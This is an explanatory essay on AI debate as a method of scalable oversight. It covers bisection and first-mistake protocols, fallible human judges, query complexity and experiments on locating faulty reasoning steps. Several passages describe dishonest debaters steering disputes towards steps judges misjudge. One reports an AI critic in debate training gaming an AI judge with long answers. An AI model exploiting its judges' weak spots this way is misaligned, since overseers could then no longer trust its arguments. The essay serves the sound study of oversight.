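Suppose Alice argues that a charity can afford its plans for next year:

1. The charity has a grant of £60,000, which it may spend only on equipment.
2. It will receive £30,000 in donations.
3. So it has £90,000 to spend.
4. Salaries will cost £50,000.
5. Equipment will cost £35,000.
6. The total is £85,000, so the charity can afford its plans.

Alice gives step 3 as the midpoint. If Bob challenges the first half, the judge adds £60,000 and £30,000 and finds no error. If he challenges the second half, the judge compares £85,000 with £90,000 and again finds no error. But the charity can't pay its staff, because salaries cost £50,000 and only the £30,000 in donations can go towards them.

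Both halves pass because the midpoint, "£90,000 to spend", has a different meaning in each. In the first half it means that the charity's income is £90,000, which is true, but in the second it means that the charity can spend £90,000 on whatever it likes, which is false. A complete midpoint would be "£30,000 for any purpose and £60,000 for equipment only", and the second half would fail at the step about salaries.

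One remedy is to let Bob name a condition that the midpoint leaves out, instead of choosing one of the two halves. Irving and colleagues suggest something similar for questions that depend on many pieces of evidence, where one player summarises the evidence and the other may challenge any part of the summary. A dishonest Bob could list irrelevant conditions until the debate runs out of time, so the judge could require him to say which later step fails once Alice adds the condition.

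Complete midpoints can also be long. If a proof has 1,000 lemmas and the second half may use any of the first 500, the midpoint has to list all 500. A machine's configuration, by contrast, stays the same size however long the run is, which is why halving the run saves the judge so much work.

People easily miss gaps of this kind. The research organisation Ought (2020) asked experts to read film reviews by Roger Ebert and write claims about them that were either clearly true or clearly false. Each expert supported their claims with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was, given the support. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

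Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim without any support did no better than chance. With two levels of support, the combined judgments accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. But Ought chose the threshold for accepting a claim after seeing the data, and two other reasonable settings gave 59 and 55 per cent.

Under one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out because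 the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

### Naming the first mistake

In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice says that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge has never seen most of the terms in the lemma, the theorem or the definition.

When Alice calls this the first mistake, she accepts everything before it. Otherwise she could answer Bob by rejecting Theorem 14.2 too, then the earlier results he derives it from, and so on until the debate reached its turn limit. Because she has accepted Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6, she can only deny that the lemma follows from them. Bob then breaks the inference into smaller steps, and Alice must again name the first wrong one. The disputed passage shrinks each time until it is a single inference.

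Halving reaches the same position, where the debaters agree on every earlier statement and dispute the next one, but it takes log₂ T rounds. Alice gets there in one move because the proof is already written down and she can cite a page.

The last inference may still contain words that the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics:

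1. The free functor that turns sets into groups is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
3. A functor can have only one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

If Alice accepts the first three statements and rejects the fourth, a judge who knows no category theory can still see that she is wrong.

This example also omits a condition. Left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism, so two of them can differ in their details but must have the same structure. Statements 3 and 4 both leave this out, so the inference still works. But if a later step treated two such functors as literally identical, the judge would have no reason to object. Irving and colleagues wonder whether a debater could slip in a logical-looking statement with a hidden flaw that the opponent fails to point out.

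The first-mistake rule settles whether a proof contains an error, but a theorem can be true even if its proof is flawed. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, used an AI system to check 11 mathematical preprints by OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, but the main results held after corrections. A debater who defended one of the uncorrected proofs would have lost, despite being right about the theorem. The same thing happens in other subjects. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), AI models look for the first error in solutions to physics problems, and their instructions include a warning that a solution can reach the right answer through a false step.

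### Judges who see only part of the debate

A judge who can follow only three statements at a time can still decide a bisection debate if Alice keeps repeating the endpoints. The formal result holds because every check is local and exact. Irving and colleagues compare this judge to an amateur who judges a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score.

People compare meanings rather than symbols. Alice might say "an income of £90,000" in one round, "£90,000 to spend" in the next, and "£90,000 for salaries and equipment" in the third. Each phrase is a plausible paraphrase of the one before, and a judge who has forgotten the first can't tell how far the meaning has shifted. Small mistakes also accumulate, so a person who loses track of an endpoint in 1 per cent of rounds has only a 67 per cent chance of getting through 40 rounds without a mistake.

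*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a reviewer who makes mistakes of this kind. With no opponent involved, the reviewer asks an AI system for details of its argument and checks them one by one, rejecting the claim at the first failure and accepting it after enough successes. Each extra check gives both true and false claims another chance to fail. Suppose a false claim has an even chance of passing each check, and the reviewer wrongly fails a sound detail 2 per cent of the time. Ten checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 0.1 per cent, but they also reject 18 per cent of true claims. In a bisection debate, Bob searches for the error and the judge makes only one substantive check, although keeping track of the endpoints takes some care in every round.

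A judge with limited patience also benefits from midpoints. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies debates in which each turn reveals one true fact and the judge can verify only one fact per debate. If the answer depends on N facts, N turns for each debater are always enough, but a shorter debate can end in error. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 16 switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Until the judge knows all 16, odd and even remain equally likely. An honest debater may need 16 turns, because the opponent can spend every turn on irrelevant facts. If Alice could instead state in each round how many switches are on in each half, and Bob could pick a half with a false count, they would reach a single switch after four rounds.

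### Steering towards the judge's weak spots

The theorem assumes that the judge always checks the last step correctly. A human judge will sometimes get it wrong, and the debaters influence which step comes last. As the eight-step example showed, Alice can put her one false step anywhere in the run. If Alice is honest, a dishonest Bob can choose halves that lead to any step he likes, including a correct one that the judge is likely to reject.

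Suppose an argument contains three kinds of step:

| Kind of step | Share of steps | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 60% | 0.5% |
| Looking up a fact | 38% | 2% |
| Reasoning about conditional probabilities | 2% | 30% |

On a random step, the judge is wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. But a dishonest Alice will put her false step among those involving conditional probabilities and win 30 per cent of her debates, about 18 times the judge's average error rate. Making these steps rarer barely helps, because even if they were only one in a million, a run of 2^40 steps would still contain about a million of them.

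Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, training, and avoiding questions that people can't judge reliably. A majority vote works well if people make different mistakes. If each judge has a 30 per cent chance of error, independently of the others, a majority of 21 judges is wrong only 2.6 per cent of the time. But if 70 per cent of people misjudge a certain step, the same majority is wrong 97 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking one person. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also distinguishes random noise, which a protocol can overcome by asking people more often, from systematic error, to which it must also be robust.

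One source of shared mistakes is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that such biases can lead to systematic errors when people evaluate AI systems more capable than themselves. Irving and colleagues argue that debate should work once judges are good enough, but whether people are good enough is an empirical question.

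Their own experiment shows how successful lies can concentrate on a particular weakness. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and made rival claims about what it was. They took turns revealing pixels to a neural network, which had to decide between the claims after seeing six. The network identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels and 88.9 per cent after a debate. Its errors on random pixels were spread widely, but most successful lies in the debates involved 8s and 9s. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This was probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not show the dark spots where an 8 would have had a stroke.

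Training can find such weaknesses without anyone intending it. In early experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the AI critic soon dominated the debates by writing long answers, which the AI judge favoured. The researchers now expect debate training to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players, for instance with a word limit. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation affects AI research in general in the same way, leaving the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

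Long chains of uncertain judgements are a problem even when nobody is lying. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 per cent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true only if a majority of the published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be lying about at least a quarter of the papers she says support it, and Bob can check one of those at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, a single error would overturn the claim, so Bob may object to the argument itself.

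An argument split in half is sensitive in this way, so if Bob doesn't know where the error is, he still has only a 1/T chance of reaching it. Li and colleagues prove that unless the claim has a less sensitive argument, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

### How little a judge has to read

In "Debate is efficient with your time", published in February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's work by the number of bits the judge reads, not counting the length of the debate or the debaters' own work. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to always reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. The bits may come from the input or the debate, and the judge may choose each one after seeing the previous one.

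If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the debate query complexity must be greater than log₂ n, by the counting argument given earlier.

The paper gives two upper bounds for a function that a circuit computes:

- **Depth plus one.** The debaters play the circuit game described earlier, following a path from the output to one bit of the original input. The judge reads one bit per level to learn their path, and then the input bit.
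- **The logarithm of the size, plus three.** This is the cost of the cross-examination described earlier.

For a balanced tree of "and" and "or" gates with 1,024 input bits and ten levels, the first method takes 11 bits, which is the minimum, and the second takes 13. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the first takes 1,001 bits and the second takes 23.

The functions for which the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the fixed advice mentioned earlier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 bits are enough for an input of a million bits. That figure is consistent with a final check of about a million gates. If the check needed 10^18 gates, the judge would read about 63 bits, which is still very few.

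Proving that a function needs many more bits than the minimum would be hard. If some problem in NP needed at least log₂ n + 6 bits, every circuit for it would have at least 8n gates, but the best proven lower bound for an explicit function is about 5n.

Cross-examination and bisection both force a false claim to fail at one identifiable step, but cross-examination finds that step in a single move instead of many rounds. In the protocol that combines them, the debaters first bisect the run, and Alice then writes out the judge's check of that debate. For the earlier run of 2^100 steps, the bisection debate is 11,513 bits long. If checking it takes 100,000 gates, the judge reads only 20 bits.

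The combination helps a fallible judge in one way: every final check concerns a single logic gate, so Alice can't steer the dispute towards a more confusing kind of step. But the method requires a circuit for the judge's reasoning, and nobody can write one for how a person reads a paragraph. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is opaque, such as a large language model, and whether debates between real language models would show the logarithmic scaling.

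### Experiments on finding the faulty step

No published experiment appears to test midpoint bisection, in which one debater states midpoints and another chooses halves. Recent debate experiments mostly use short exchanges about a whole answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each debater three turns to defend a true or a false statement. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic agrees or disagrees with a stronger model's answer before a weaker model judges it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked 16 people to locate errors in AI models' reasoning, but they used a visual tool and there were no debaters.

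Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of halving in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Three experts marked the earliest step in each log whose correction would have led to success. The work took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the cases. The researchers then asked the language model GPT-4o to find the same step in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by going through it one step at a time, or by choosing the half that contained the error and repeating this on that half.

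| Method | Correct step, short logs | Correct step, long logs | Tokens used, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | none |
| Whole log at once | 13.5% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Halving | 16.6% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| One step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% | 87,720 |

The short logs had at most 10 steps and the long ones had between 5 and 130. Telling the model the correct answer to the task raised the accuracy of halving to 24.0 per cent on the short logs but made no difference on the long ones.

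The results for halving are poor partly because the search cannot recover from a wrong choice. On a log of about 30 steps, a model that picked the right half 59 per cent of the time would find the faulty step in about 7 per cent of cases. GPT-4o had to guess where the error was from the text alone, whereas in a bisection debate it would have had a specific midpoint to assess and an opponent who could exploit a wrong choice. Nobody has measured how much this would help.

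Newer models are much better at the underlying task. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models found the faulty step in 43 to 52 per cent of short logs and 25 to 39 per cent of long ones. The long-log figures are all multiples of 1/28, so a single log changes them by almost four percentage points. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the halving method.

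The internal activity of seven smaller models often revealed the faulty step even when the model's answer was wrong. Qwen 7B named the right step in none of the long logs when asked directly, but a simple classifier trained on its internal activity found it in 29 per cent. A debater can therefore have information about where an error is without using it.

The system that Nie and colleagues used on the OpenAI preprints splits a proof into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again. Unlike a bisection debate, it searches every part. One model looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in each of up to six smaller pieces, and another judges each suspected error. On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This supports the idea behind debate that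 a judge can recognise a flaw more easily once someone points it out.

When limited to wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of valid proofs, the system rejected 58 per cent of invalid ones, while repeated votes on the whole proof rejected 36 per cent. Most of the benefit came from the first two levels of splitting. Both models always received the full problem and proof, because a piece judged by itself can look wrong when it depends on something stated elsewhere.
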